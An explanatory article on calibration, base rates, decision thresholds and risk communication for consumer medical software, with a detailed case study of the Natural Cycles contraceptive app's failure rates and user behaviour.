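# Communicating calibrated uncertainty when consumer AI predictions drive personal medical decisions

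## What calibration means for a medical prediction

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a predictor gives and how often the predicted outcomes happen. Of all cases given a 20% probability, about 20% should turn out true. Consumer medical predictions are software estimates about people's own bodies that they act on without a clinician's involvement. Fertility apps estimate which days of a cycle carry a risk of pregnancy. Symptom checkers and general-purpose chatbots suggest what an illness might be and how soon to seek care. Continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear, estimate blood glucose every few minutes from the fluid under the skin. All of these products work from incomplete evidence, so their outputs are sometimes wrong, and a sensible user would want to know how often.

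A woman with diabetes might use three such products in one morning. Her fertility app shows a green day, which means "not fertile". She describes a pain in her side to a chatbot, which advises her to see a doctor within 48 hours. Her glucose sensor reads 62 milligrams per decilitre, a little under the usual cut-off of 70 for low blood sugar. Each output is based on a probability that the product doesn't show her.

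In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a new version of Natural Cycles, a Swedish contraceptive app. The clearance documents describe an algorithm that estimates the probabilities of ovulation and menstruation (FDA, 2026). In birth-control mode, the app reduces these estimates to red or green, with green marking the days it labels safe. In the mode for users who want a child, it shows fertile days on a scale. Some green days are wrong. *Fertile-window misclassification in period-tracking applications and associated pregnancy risk*, by Brondolin, Hadengue and colleagues, reports that an FDA-cleared digital contraceptive labelled at least one fertile day as safe in 3% of the 543,167 cycles analysed. The research group includes the founders of Natural Cycles, so the figure comes from an interested party.

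*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a 2026 test of OpenAI's health assistant, used four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. A chatbot may never compute a probability before choosing a level, but advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours makes sense only if the chance of something dangerous is too high to wait weeks and too low to justify an emergency visit.

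There is good data on the accuracy of the glucose reading. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for one sensor, the Dexcom G7 15 Day, compares its readings with laboratory measurements of blood from 130 adults. When the sensor read between 61 and 80, the laboratory value was in the same range 74.2% of the time. It was between 40 and 60 in 8.0% of cases and between 81 and 120 in 17.7%. When the sensor read between 40 and 60, the laboratory value was 60 or less in 53.6% of cases. A reading of 62 is near the bottom of the 61 to 80 range, so the chance that her true value is 60 or less is probably higher than 8%. Her screen shows a number and a trend arrow, but not these probabilities.

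### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is how well a predictor separates people who have or will develop a condition from those who don't and won't. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

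A predictor can be well calibrated without being able to tell who is sick and who is healthy, and vice versa. Suppose that 10 in 100 users of a symptom checker have a certain infection, and the checker gives every user a 10% chance of having it. The checker is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the people given that prediction have the infection. But its AUC is 0.5, so nobody can use it to decide which users should see a doctor.

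The opposite failure, ranking patients well but giving them the wrong probabilities, is harder to notice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. If someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, the AUC would not change, because it depends only on how patients are ranked, but even a woman at extreme risk would fall below any threshold for major surgery. The real ADNEX also underestimated risk, though less severely. On 894 women whose data had not been used to build it, its AUC was high, at 0.91, but 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied.

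A model with a higher AUC can still lead to worse advice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.776 for NICE Framingham and 0.771 for QRISK2, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% cut-off, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would select 110. Yet appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine have repeatedly found that calibration is the measure studies most often omit, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery.

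Calibration can also be defined more or less strictly. The loosest definition requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall rate of the condition. The definition above is stricter, requiring predicted and actual rates to match at every level of predicted risk. The strictest requires them to match for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian. The difference between the last two matters to an individual user, because a group of people who all get "10%" may be half people at 2% risk and half at 18%, and the predictions will still look well calibrated. No one can check the figure for a single person, because that person either has the condition or does not.

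### Scoring a set of predictions

The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into one number. For each person, take the predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the person has the condition and 0 if not. Square the difference, then average over all *n* people:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 10 have a condition, and three tools estimate each person's risk of having it. The base-rate tool gives everyone 10%. The calibrated tool gives 30% to a higher-risk group of 20 people, six of whom have the condition, and 5% to the other 80, four of whom have it. The overconfident tool finds the same two groups but gives the smaller one 60%.

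| Tool | Predicted risk | Observed proportion | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | 10% for all | 10% | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated | 5% / 30% | 5% / 30% | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| Overconfident | 5% / 60% | 5% / 30% | 0.72 | 0.098 |

The overconfident tool separates people exactly as well as the calibrated one, but it scores worse than the tool that separates nobody. A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, shows why. It plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed proportion on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of people. The calibrated tool's two points fall on the diagonal. The overconfident tool has a point far below it, where the predicted risk is 60% and the observed proportion is 30%. With real data the points are noisy, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without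 it for a precise curve.

The Brier score alone is a poor guide to calibration. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a tool gets a score equal to the prevalence minus its square if it gives everyone the prevalence as their risk. For a condition that affects 1 person in 100, that is 0.0099. A tool that gave everyone a risk of zero would score almost the same, 0.01, despite being wrong about every person who had the condition. Brier scores from different populations also can't be compared. Lower scores are better, but in Hoessly's simulations a model that overstated risk by ten percentage points scored 0.064 in one population, while a model that gave every patient's true risk scored 0.168 in another.

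### Base rates

The base rate is how common a condition is among the people being assessed, before any test or prediction. It affects what a warning means more than most people expect. Suppose a condition affects 1% of a tool's users, and the tool flags 90% of the people who have it (90% sensitivity) and gives no warning to 90% of those who do not (90% specificity).

Of 1,000 users, 10 have the condition and the tool flags 9 of them. Of the 990 who do not have it, the tool flags 99. That makes 108 flagged users, of whom 9 are ill, or about 8%. In general form:

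P(condition | flag) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

which here is 0.009 / 0.108 = 0.083. A maker could advertise such a tool as "90% accurate" quite truthfully, and eleven of every twelve people it alarmed would be well. The absence of a flag is worth much more: of the 892 users without one, a single person has the condition.

Glucose alerts show the same pattern. In the Dexcom study, the alert at 55 caught 82.6% of the episodes in which blood glucose fell below that level, but 53.0% of the alerts were false, compared with 17.7% for the alert at 70. Part of the difference is due to rarity, since the study recorded 298 episodes below 55 and 2,113 below 70. Another part is due to how "false" is defined. An alert at 55 counts as false if the person's glucose was 57, even though that level is hardly safe and the person might still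 want the alert.

### Why calibration does not travel

The same arithmetic explains why a calibrated tool can lose its calibration when it is used in a different population. Suppose the maker develops the tool above in a hospital clinic where 10% of patients have the condition. Half of the flagged patients there are ill (90 of 180), so the tool correctly shows them a 50% risk. The maker then releases it to the public, where 1% have the condition. The tool still shows flagged users a 50% risk, although only 8% of them are ill. Consumer products are more prone to this problem than most because anyone can download an app, including many healthy people.

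Prevalence is only one cause of miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) list others: clinics measure the same thing in different ways, treatment and referral habits change over the years, and a model too complex for its data learns noise, which makes its probabilities too extreme for new patients. They describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the rate was 44%. The model overestimated risk there, although the higher prevalence would lead one to expect underestimates, and its predictions were also too extreme. Knowing the local prevalence would therefore not have been enough to predict the error.

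Refitting the model to the Innsbruck data improved its calibration. Refitting is the standard remedy, but it requires knowing who turned out to be ill, so a company that never learns this about its users cannot do it.

### From a probability to advice

To decide whether a probability is high enough to act on, the software or its maker needs a threshold, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the condition is present, and *H* the harm of acting when it is absent. At probability *p*, acting has an expected gain of *pB* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*H*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

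Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied this reasoning to doctors' decisions in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two probability thresholds. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, test further between the two, and treat at once above the higher one. A triage scale with four levels needs three thresholds to separate them.

The data don't determine *B* and *H*. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, at which a clinician accepts up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer correctly treated. When researchers asked specialists in different countries about the same operation, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, or from nineteen unnecessary operations per cancer down to one and a half. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that thresholds should be based on medical rather than statistical arguments, and that the weights may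 vary with the patient's preferences.

The same holds for the green day. A woman who regards unprotected sex on a fertile day as 49 times worse than a needless red day should want red whenever the chance of being fertile exceeds 2%. Another woman, who would not much mind a pregnancy and puts the ratio at four, has a threshold of 20%. One fixed cut-off cannot suit both women. Whoever sets the cut-off is judging how much an unplanned pregnancy matters compared with a day of condoms. The trade-off also appears in the clearance documents for Natural Cycles, where the rules for adding new temperature-sensing wearables put pregnancies from false green days under safety and unnecessary red days under "user satisfaction".

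In the United States, the FDA reviews some of these choices. A medical device is, roughly, any product, including software, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease or for affecting how the body works. Whether the FDA regulates a product therefore depends largely on its intended use, meaning what the maker says or shows it is for. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* divides devices into three classes by risk. Class II devices must meet special controls, which are binding requirements for one type of device, such as performance standards, particular labelling or monitoring after sale. Most reach the market by the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), the two must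 have the same intended use, and either the same technology or a different one that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness. The 2026 version of Natural Cycles took this route with its own earlier version as the predicate. Where no predicate exists, a novel device of low or moderate risk can enter Class I or II through the process described in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, and can then serve as a predicate for others. Class III devices need premarket approval, which FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* says requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness, whereas 510(k) review is comparative.

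### Where uncertainty gets lost

Uncertainty can be lost when the model makes an estimate from the data, when the estimate is displayed, when the woman reads it, and when she acts on it that morning.

The estimate may be wrong or too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of in vitro fertilisation, where a model that overstates the chance of a live birth gives couples false hope, even if it ranks them correctly by their chances. With chatbots, the confidence a language model expresses may also not match its accuracy. The display may then discard a good estimate. A two-colour screen, for example, shows a 3% chance and a 0.1% chance the same way if both fall on the same side of the cut-off. Even when the screen shows the number, wording and format affect what users take from it, as experiments on how people read risks have shown.

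Finally, a test of the software alone cannot measure what patients do after receiving its advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of the patients whom the software classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within the next 48 hours. Some of them may have judged their condition better than the software did, since over-triage, meaning advice more urgent than the case needed, ranged from 8% to 29% in the studies that reported it.

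## How people read a stated medical risk

If a symptom checker shows the message "There is a 30% chance that this is an infection," what the user learns depends on what she thinks the 30% is a share of. Much of the evidence on how people read such statements comes from studies of weather forecasts and drug leaflets, which have given the public probabilities for decades.

### What the percentage refers to

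*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a survey of 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. Each person chose whether a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose that meaning, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer in Europe was 30% of the time.

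Most people could correctly restate 30% as 3 in 10, but they disagreed about the reference class, the set of cases that the 30% is a share of. People who had lived with probability forecasts for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to interpret them correctly (r = 0.2).

The misreading hardly affected decisions about umbrellas. On average, people who read the chance of rain as a share of days would take an umbrella at 56%, and people who read it as a share of the region would take one at 51%. In medicine, a misreading can matter more. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that 30–50% of their sexual encounters would go wrong. Patients seemed more at ease when he instead said that three to five of every ten patients had such problems.

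Readers can misread figures about fertility apps in the same way. Brondolin and colleagues reported that 3% of cycles had at least one fertile day labelled safe. A reader could easily take the 3% for the share of days labelled safe that are actually fertile, or the share of women who become pregnant.

Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding a sentence to the rain forecast saying that in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. This is also a claim that the predictions are calibrated, so a company can honestly copy the wording only if it has checked its own predictions against outcomes.

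### Words for risk

Many doctors describe risks without numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetrician-gynaecologists routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. European drug leaflets use a fixed scale of words, which the European Commission recommended in 1998. "Very common" means that a side effect occurs in more than 10% of patients, "common" 1% to 10%, "uncommon" 0.1% to 1%, "rare" 0.01% to 0.1%, and "very rare" less than 0.01%.

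Readers take words such as "common" and "rare" to mean far higher risks than intended. Webster, Weinman and Rubin (2017), in *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets*, asked 1,003 adults in England how many of 10,000 people taking a drug would get a side effect that the leaflet described with such words. For mild effects such as headache, 81.2% put "common" above 1 in 10, and 84.4% did so for "very common". Estimates were lower for severe effects such as seizures, but most people still put both words above 1 in 10. Readers did no better with other wordings, such as "likely" or "high chance". The answers fell into two clusters, roughly "likely" and "not likely", so readers distinguished only about two of the scale's five levels.

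Across the 33 studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, people on average took "common" to mean a 59% chance and "rare" to mean 10%. Their estimate for "rare" was at least a hundred times the intended figure. They took "unlikely", a word any health app might use, to mean 18% on average, with individual answers from 0 to 85%.

Stating a risk as a number reduces overestimation but doesn't eliminate it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read "common" estimated the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%, and even 2.1% is more than twenty times the upper limit for "rare".

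Current European guidance suggests printing the word and the number for a risk together. In a 339-person trial that Yang and colleagues also describe, this raised people's estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel, four of them significantly. Other trials found different results. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a review of 466 findings from 161 articles, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) judge the evidence on combining the two too inconsistent to support a conclusion.

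The effect on behaviour is less certain. In eight of ten findings in that review, words changed people's intentions, such as whether to take a drug, more than numbers did. But most of this research uses questionnaires about imaginary medicines. Yang and colleagues found only one randomised study that went beyond stated beliefs. It gave everyone a placebo, and 54.5% of those who read the standard negative wording about side effects blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read positive wording.

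### Counts, percentages and comparisons

A natural frequency states a risk as a count of people in a named group, such as "7 in 100 women of your age". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 paper on explaining the risk of broken bones, calls natural frequencies consistently easier to understand than percentages. But they don't change how large a single risk seems. Ancker and colleagues give five main comparisons of percentages with counts such as 10 in 100, none of which showed a significant difference. Much of the improvement in understanding may come from naming the group, which a percentage can do too.

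Counts help more when someone has to combine a base rate with a test result. The sensitivity and specificity of the tool in the previous section are conditional probabilities. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct result if the user is ill, and specificity is the chance of a correct result if the user is healthy. To work out her own chance of illness from these, a flagged user needs Bayes' rule, the formula given in that section. With counts, she only has to see that 9 of the 108 flagged users are ill.

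*Beyond Fracture Probability* reports that even children can solve such problems with counts, although they fail with conditional probabilities. The title of a paper by Weber, Binder and Krauss, "Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies" (in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019), suggests that most adults still fail with either format. An app can spare its users this problem by doing the arithmetic and telling them that about 8 in 100 people with this warning are ill.

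Some ways of writing a risk as a count distort how people judge it. In 16 of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected, people judged a risk to be larger, or worried more about it, when they read it as "1 in 20" rather than "5 in 100" or "5%". Lipkus concluded the opposite in an older review, which *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* summarises, finding that small numbers such as 1 in 10 make a risk seem less probable. The newer evidence is more extensive, but the six findings without an effect suggest that the effect depends on the setting.

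The "1 in" format also makes risks hard to compare, since 1 in 25 is a higher risk than 1 in 40 even though 40 is the larger number. The order is obvious when the same risks are written as 40 in 1,000 and 25 in 1,000. Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, find strong evidence that a constant denominator helps people calculate. Experiments conflict on whether a larger denominator makes a single risk seem bigger.

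Software probably shouldn't give a risk to two decimal places, as in 4.37%. In one experiment described in Ancker and colleagues' review, extra decimals made a risk seem larger, and people trusted the figure most when it had one decimal place or none.

Relative risks leave out the starting risk. "Doubles your risk" can describe a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 or from 10 to 20 in 100. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) reports that relative differences influence what people intend to do more than absolute risks do, while absolute risks let people calculate more accurately. A company would therefore choose relative risks to persuade its users and absolute risks to inform them.

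A company can also choose whether to state the chance of success or the chance of failure. Ancker and colleagues collected eleven findings on good outcomes, and in all of them success seemed more likely when people read the chance of success than when they read the matching chance of failure. A fertility app would probably sound safer if its company advertised "98% of green days are correct" rather than "2 in 100 green days are wrong".

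### Icon arrays

An icon array is a grid of icons, often 100, with those representing affected people in a different colour. *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array* reports that these arrays often improve recall and comprehension compared with text alone, and cites some evidence that they particularly help people who are poor with numbers. In one clinical study it cites, however, patients remembered exact numbers less well when an array accompanied the count.

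Icon arrays can also help people tell risks apart. In the *Too Worried to Judge* experiment, people rated a 20% and a 33% chance differently on an eight-point scale when they saw icons, but the same when they read frequencies. The icons also had more emotional impact than the frequencies.

An array that shows all 100 figures tends to make a risk seem smaller than the number alone does. Showing only the four affected figures makes the risk seem larger. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for both effects as strong.

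### Risk that accumulates

If the chance of an event is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An event with a 5% risk each year has a 40% chance of happening at least once in ten years. The same calculation gives the ten-year risk from a contraceptive's annual failure rate, if the rate stays constant.

*Narrative visualizations*, a 2025 study of how to depict accumulating risks, reports that people underestimate these risks on average, but that the average may combine some people whose estimates are far too low with others whose estimates are slightly too high. A quiz about the risk of exposure to COVID-19 at events of different sizes showed a similar spread. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* reports that the average guess was only 2.5 percentage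 points too low, but that many people guessed far too high or far too low, even though the website gave the correct answers on another page.

An app could calculate the ten-year risk and show it to its users. But according to *Narrative visualizations*, people find the accumulated total implausible and then distrust the data. Showing the annual risk next to the total, with the accumulated risk for each year in between, might make the total easier to believe.

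### Saying that the estimate is uncertain

A tool may estimate a risk at 10% when its data fit anything from 5% to 20%. Disclosing this uncertainty seems to have a limited effect on how people respond to the estimate. In three findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, verbal explanations such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person" changed neither how large a risk seemed nor how much it worried people. Twelve findings compared a single figure with a range or a graph of the uncertainty. In five, showing the uncertainty made the risk seem larger or more worrying, and the other seven showed no difference. Only one finding concerned what people intended to do, and it showed no effect.

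The review has five findings on trust. Longman and colleagues found that wide confidence intervals (ranges that express statistical uncertainty) made the information seem less credible, but narrow ones did not. Two other studies found that intervals had no effect on trust. It is arguably right to trust an imprecise estimate less, but the wide intervals also made the risk seem larger, and imprecision alone is no reason to think that a risk is high. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues conclude that communicating uncertainty needs more research, which is fair given how few studies have measured trust or choice.

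### Numbers or plain advice

One objection is that many people cannot use numbers well, however carefully they are presented. Peters, in *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, writes that less numerate people rely less on numbers and more on emotion, mood and trust in experts when they make decisions. For them, "see a doctor today" may be more useful than any percentage. The Institute for Healthcare Advancement's *Why Are You Giving Me This Number?* reports a talk in which Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who co-wrote the reviews above, made a similar point. He argued that a duty to be transparent does not override the need to be useful at that moment, and suggested focusing on the "harm anchor", the point at which something needs to happen.

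Plain instructions can work very well. Yang and colleagues describe a test of a US label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Of the 710 consumers tested, 98.2% understood that they should give the first dose, but only 81.1% understood the whole sequence of checking the person, giving the drug and calling for help.

The right response to a 2% chance of being fertile depends on a woman's preferences, whereas the right response to an overdose hardly depends on the rescuer's. A woman who sees only a green day, without the percentage, can't apply her own threshold. In 10 of 12 samples in Andreadis and colleagues' review, a majority also said they preferred numbers, alone or with words, although less numerate people may feel less comfortable with them.

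When an app gives both a number and a recommendation, the recommendation may change how people read the number. The nearest evidence comes from labels on test results. In one experiment in Ancker and colleagues' review, adding "normal" or "positive" to a result strengthened people's reactions in the label's direction. In another, telling people how to reduce their risk of a disease made the risk seem smaller. Advice to "see a doctor today" would probably make a 4% chance feel larger. That does little harm if the user would have chosen the same threshold for seeing a doctor as the company did.

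### One risk written five ways

Suppose 4 in 100 women with certain symptoms have a kidney infection, compared with 2 in 100 of all women who use the same app.

| Wording | What it is likely to convey |
|---|---|
| "Kidney infection is common with these symptoms." | A risk well above 10% to most readers, if they read "common" as they do in drug leaflets |
| "You have a 4% chance of a kidney infection." | Roughly the right size, but 4% of what is left to the reader |
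| "You have a 1 in 25 chance of a kidney infection." | Often a larger risk than 4%, and one that is harder to compare with others |
| "You are twice as likely as our average user to have a kidney infection." | A reason to act, with no indication of how high the risk is |
| "Of 100 women with symptoms like yours, about 4 have a kidney infection and 96 do not." | About the same size as 4%, with the group clear, but no advice on whether to see a doctor |

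## Natural Cycles: what its failure rates say

Natural Cycles shows a woman who wants to avoid pregnancy a red or green day, without a percentage. The company does publish failure rates, and the best known is that about 7 in 100 women become pregnant in a year of use. That rate mostly reflects what couples do on red days, though a new user could easily mistake it for the chance that a green day is wrong.

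### How a day becomes red or green

The user takes her temperature on waking and enters the dates of her periods. She can add the results of urine tests for luteinising hormone (LH), which surges shortly before ovulation. After ovulation the body makes more progesterone, which slightly raises its resting temperature. The algorithm looks for that rise to date ovulation and uses earlier cycles to predict the next one.

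*Typical use effectiveness of Natural Cycles* (Bull, Rowland and colleagues, 2019), a company study, describes how the algorithm then chooses the colours. The six-day fertile window includes the day of ovulation, because the egg survives for up to 24 hours, and the five days before it, because sperm can live that long. The app makes these days red and adds a safety margin on either side, which depends on the woman's own pattern of ovulation. *Fertility awareness-based mobile application for contraception* (Berglund Scherwitzl, Gemzell Danielsson and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a woman with a regular 28-day cycle who ovulates on day 14. Her fertile window is days 9 to 14 and her red days run from day 6 to day 16, so five of her eleven red days are margin.

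Body temperature rises only after ovulation, so it can show that the fertile window has closed but not that it is about to open. Green days early in the cycle therefore depend on a forecast, which may be wrong if a woman ovulates much earlier than usual.

The app deals with uncertainty by adding red days, and it adds more when temperatures are missing. In the 2016 study, 41% of days in the first recorded cycle were green, and a woman with regular cycles could expect 58% once the algorithm had learned her pattern. The company could make green days safer by widening the margin, but Berglund Scherwitzl and colleagues say it also wanted enough green days to keep users satisfied and willing to use protection on red days. Women with fewer than 50% green days were 41% more likely to stop using the app.

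### Two colours or eight levels

The FDA's 2018 review of the app, available on Innolitics, a site that collects FDA device records, describes what users see. Users avoiding pregnancy see "Not fertile" on green days and "Use protection" on red days. Users who want a child see an eight-level scale from "peak fertility" down to "unlikely", which includes an "uncertain" level that users avoiding pregnancy are never shown.

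Two colours do suit a decision that has only two options, and a woman who saw "low fertility" might talk herself into taking a risk. But the colours don't tell her whether a green day follows a confirmed ovulation or rests on a forecast. (ClinicalTrialsFinder lists a study of a contraceptive from Flo, a maker of period-tracking software, with the same two outputs.)

The explanation that a user is "very likely to be fertile" on a red day is also badly calibrated. In the study that the FDA reviewed, 48.8% of days were green, which leaves about 15 red days in a 30-day cycle. Since the fertile window lasts six days, only about two in five of those could have been fertile. The exaggeration may encourage caution, but a woman who has unprotected sex on several red days without becoming pregnant might start to doubt the warnings.

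Errors on green days are much rarer. *Clinical and technical evidence*, part of a briefing by NICE, which advises England's health service on new technology, summarises a company study in which 59% of days in the twelfth cycle were green and 0.08% were wrongly green. If both figures are shares of all days, about one green day in 700 was wrong. This fits Brondolin and colleagues' finding that 3% of cycles contained at least one fertile day labelled safe. If every user had the same 3% chance in each cycle, about a third of women would get at least one wrong green day in 13 cycles. Few of them would become pregnant as a result, because they would also have to have unprotected sex around that day and conceive.

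One weakness of the 0.08% figure is that the researchers took the "true" day of ovulation from the company's own algorithm, applied in retrospect. They would have missed any dating error that the algorithm never corrected.

### Where the pregnancies came from

A method failure is a pregnancy that follows unprotected sex on a day the app wrongly marked as not fertile. Perfect use means always following the instructions, by abstaining or using a barrier such as a condom on every red day. People who do this can still become pregnant through a method failure or a broken condom. Typical use is how people actually use the method, including their mistakes and lapses.

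The usual measure of all three is the Pearl Index, the number of pregnancies per 100 woman-years of use:

Pearl Index = 100 × pregnancies / woman-years

The FDA review covers 15,570 women who used the app between September 2017 and April 2018, for 7,353 woman-years in total. There were 475 pregnancies, so the typical-use index was 100 × 475 / 7,353, or 6.5 per 100 woman-years. The index was 1 for perfect use and 0.6 for method failure. A rate of 0.6 over 7,353 woman-years is about 44 pregnancies, so more than nine in ten of the 475 had some other cause.

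The 2016 study had a similar result, with 10 of 143 pregnancies possibly due to a wrong green day. The researchers used a strict rule that attributed any pregnancy in a cycle with a wrong green day to the app, even if the woman had logged unprotected sex on a red day closer to ovulation.

### What users did on red days

When the company asked users what protection they used on red days, 49% said condoms, 25% withdrawal, 9% abstinence and 6% a combination of methods, while 4% said they used nothing and took the risk. The FDA review treats these answers as evidence that women understood the display, and in one sense they did. Of those who said they used no protection, only 2% did not know that red meant fertile, but 47% were actually using withdrawal.

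Natural Cycles does not accept withdrawal as protection. About 20 in 100 American women who rely on it become pregnant in the first year, according to a national survey summarised in RRM Academy's *Contraception Comparative Studies*. So a quarter of respondents understood that red meant danger but responded with one of the least effective methods. "Use a condom or don't have sex" would rule out withdrawal more clearly than "Use protection". Withdrawal remained common in a later Canadian study, *Contraceptive Outcomes of the Natural Cycles Birth Control App* (Benhar, van Lamsweerde and colleagues, 2024), in which 27.7% of the women who answered the question relied on it.

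The logs are incomplete, but they show a link between red-day sex and pregnancy. In the 2016 study, 51% of the women who became pregnant had logged unprotected sex during the fertile window of that cycle, and 3% had logged at least some protected sex. The rest had logged neither.

### An average that misleads individuals

The overall index of 6.5 combines groups with quite different risks. Women who had used hormonal contraception in the 60 days before starting the app had an index of 8.6 (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 10.0). For those who had not used it for at least 12 months, it was 5.0 (4.3 to 5.7). A woman who has just stopped taking the pill and reads "6.5" sees a figure about a quarter too low for her group.

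Bull and colleagues grouped 16,331 Swedish users by their previous contraceptive method. Former condom users had a Pearl Index of 3.5, and former pill users had one of 8.1. The app seemed to work equally well for both groups, but former pill users reported more unprotected sex on red days. The researchers suggest that couples who are already used to condoms find it easier to use them on those days.

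Even the 8.1 figure is an average of couples who never skip a condom and couples who often do. The app's labelling warns that recent users of hormonal birth control have a higher risk. The app could also give each new user the figure for her own group, since the company asks about recent hormonal contraception at registration.

### Results from later studies

The largest of the company's pregnancy studies is *Perfect-use and typical-use Pearl Index of a contraceptive mobile app* (2017), with 22,785 users. Later studies, including the Canadian one, each covered a single country. *Contraceptive Effectiveness of an FDA-Cleared Birth Control App* (Pearson, Chelstowska and colleagues, 2021) covered the United States, and *Natural Cycles app* (2021) covered the United Kingdom.

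| Study | Women | Typical-use Pearl Index | Pregnant within 13 cycles | Perfect-use Pearl Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 study | 22,785 | 6.9 | 8.3% | 1.0 |
| Bull and colleagues, Sweden | 16,331 | 6.1 | 6.3% | not given |
| Pearson and colleagues, US | 5,879 | 6.2 | 7.2% | 2.0 |
| *Natural Cycles app*, UK | 12,247 | 6.1 | 7.1% | 2.0 |
| Benhar and colleagues, Canada | 8,798 | 4.3 | 4.8% | 1.7 |

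The typical-use rates are fairly stable except for the Canadian one, which is probably too low to be due to chance. Its confidence interval of 3.9 to 4.8 does not overlap with the British interval of 5.6 to 6.6. The algorithm may have improved, the Canadian women may have been more careful or had less sex, or the company may have missed more pregnancies. Only 27% of the Canadian users entered a temperature on the recommended 70% of days, which would have given many of them extra red days. Without reliable records of sex, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

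The studies are also less independent of each other than the table suggests. NICE thinks it likely that many of the same women appear in several of the company's studies.

### Pearl Index and life table

The 13-cycle figures come from a life table, which follows women cycle by cycle. For each cycle, researchers divide the number of new pregnancies by the number of women still using the app. If *d* women out of *n* become pregnant in cycle *i*, the chance of becoming pregnant by cycle 13 is

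1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*₁₃/*n*₁₃)

The Pearl Index instead divides total pregnancies by total exposure. Early cycles carry the most weight because more women are still in the study then, whereas the life table calculates the risk for each cycle separately. The two measures therefore diverge if the risk changes over time. Thirteen cycles also last slightly longer than a year for women whose cycles average 30 days. Allowing for that, the 2017 study's index of 6.9 would correspond to a 13-cycle risk of about 7.1% if the risk were constant, so the reported 8.3% suggests that the risk was higher in later cycles.

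The later steps of a life table can be very uncertain. In the first cycle of the 2016 study, 25 of 3,933 women became pregnant, which added 0.64 percentage points to the cumulative rate. By the twelfth cycle, only 138 women remained under observation, so one pregnancy added 0.68 points. Some of the other women had stopped using the app, and some had joined too late to complete twelve cycles.
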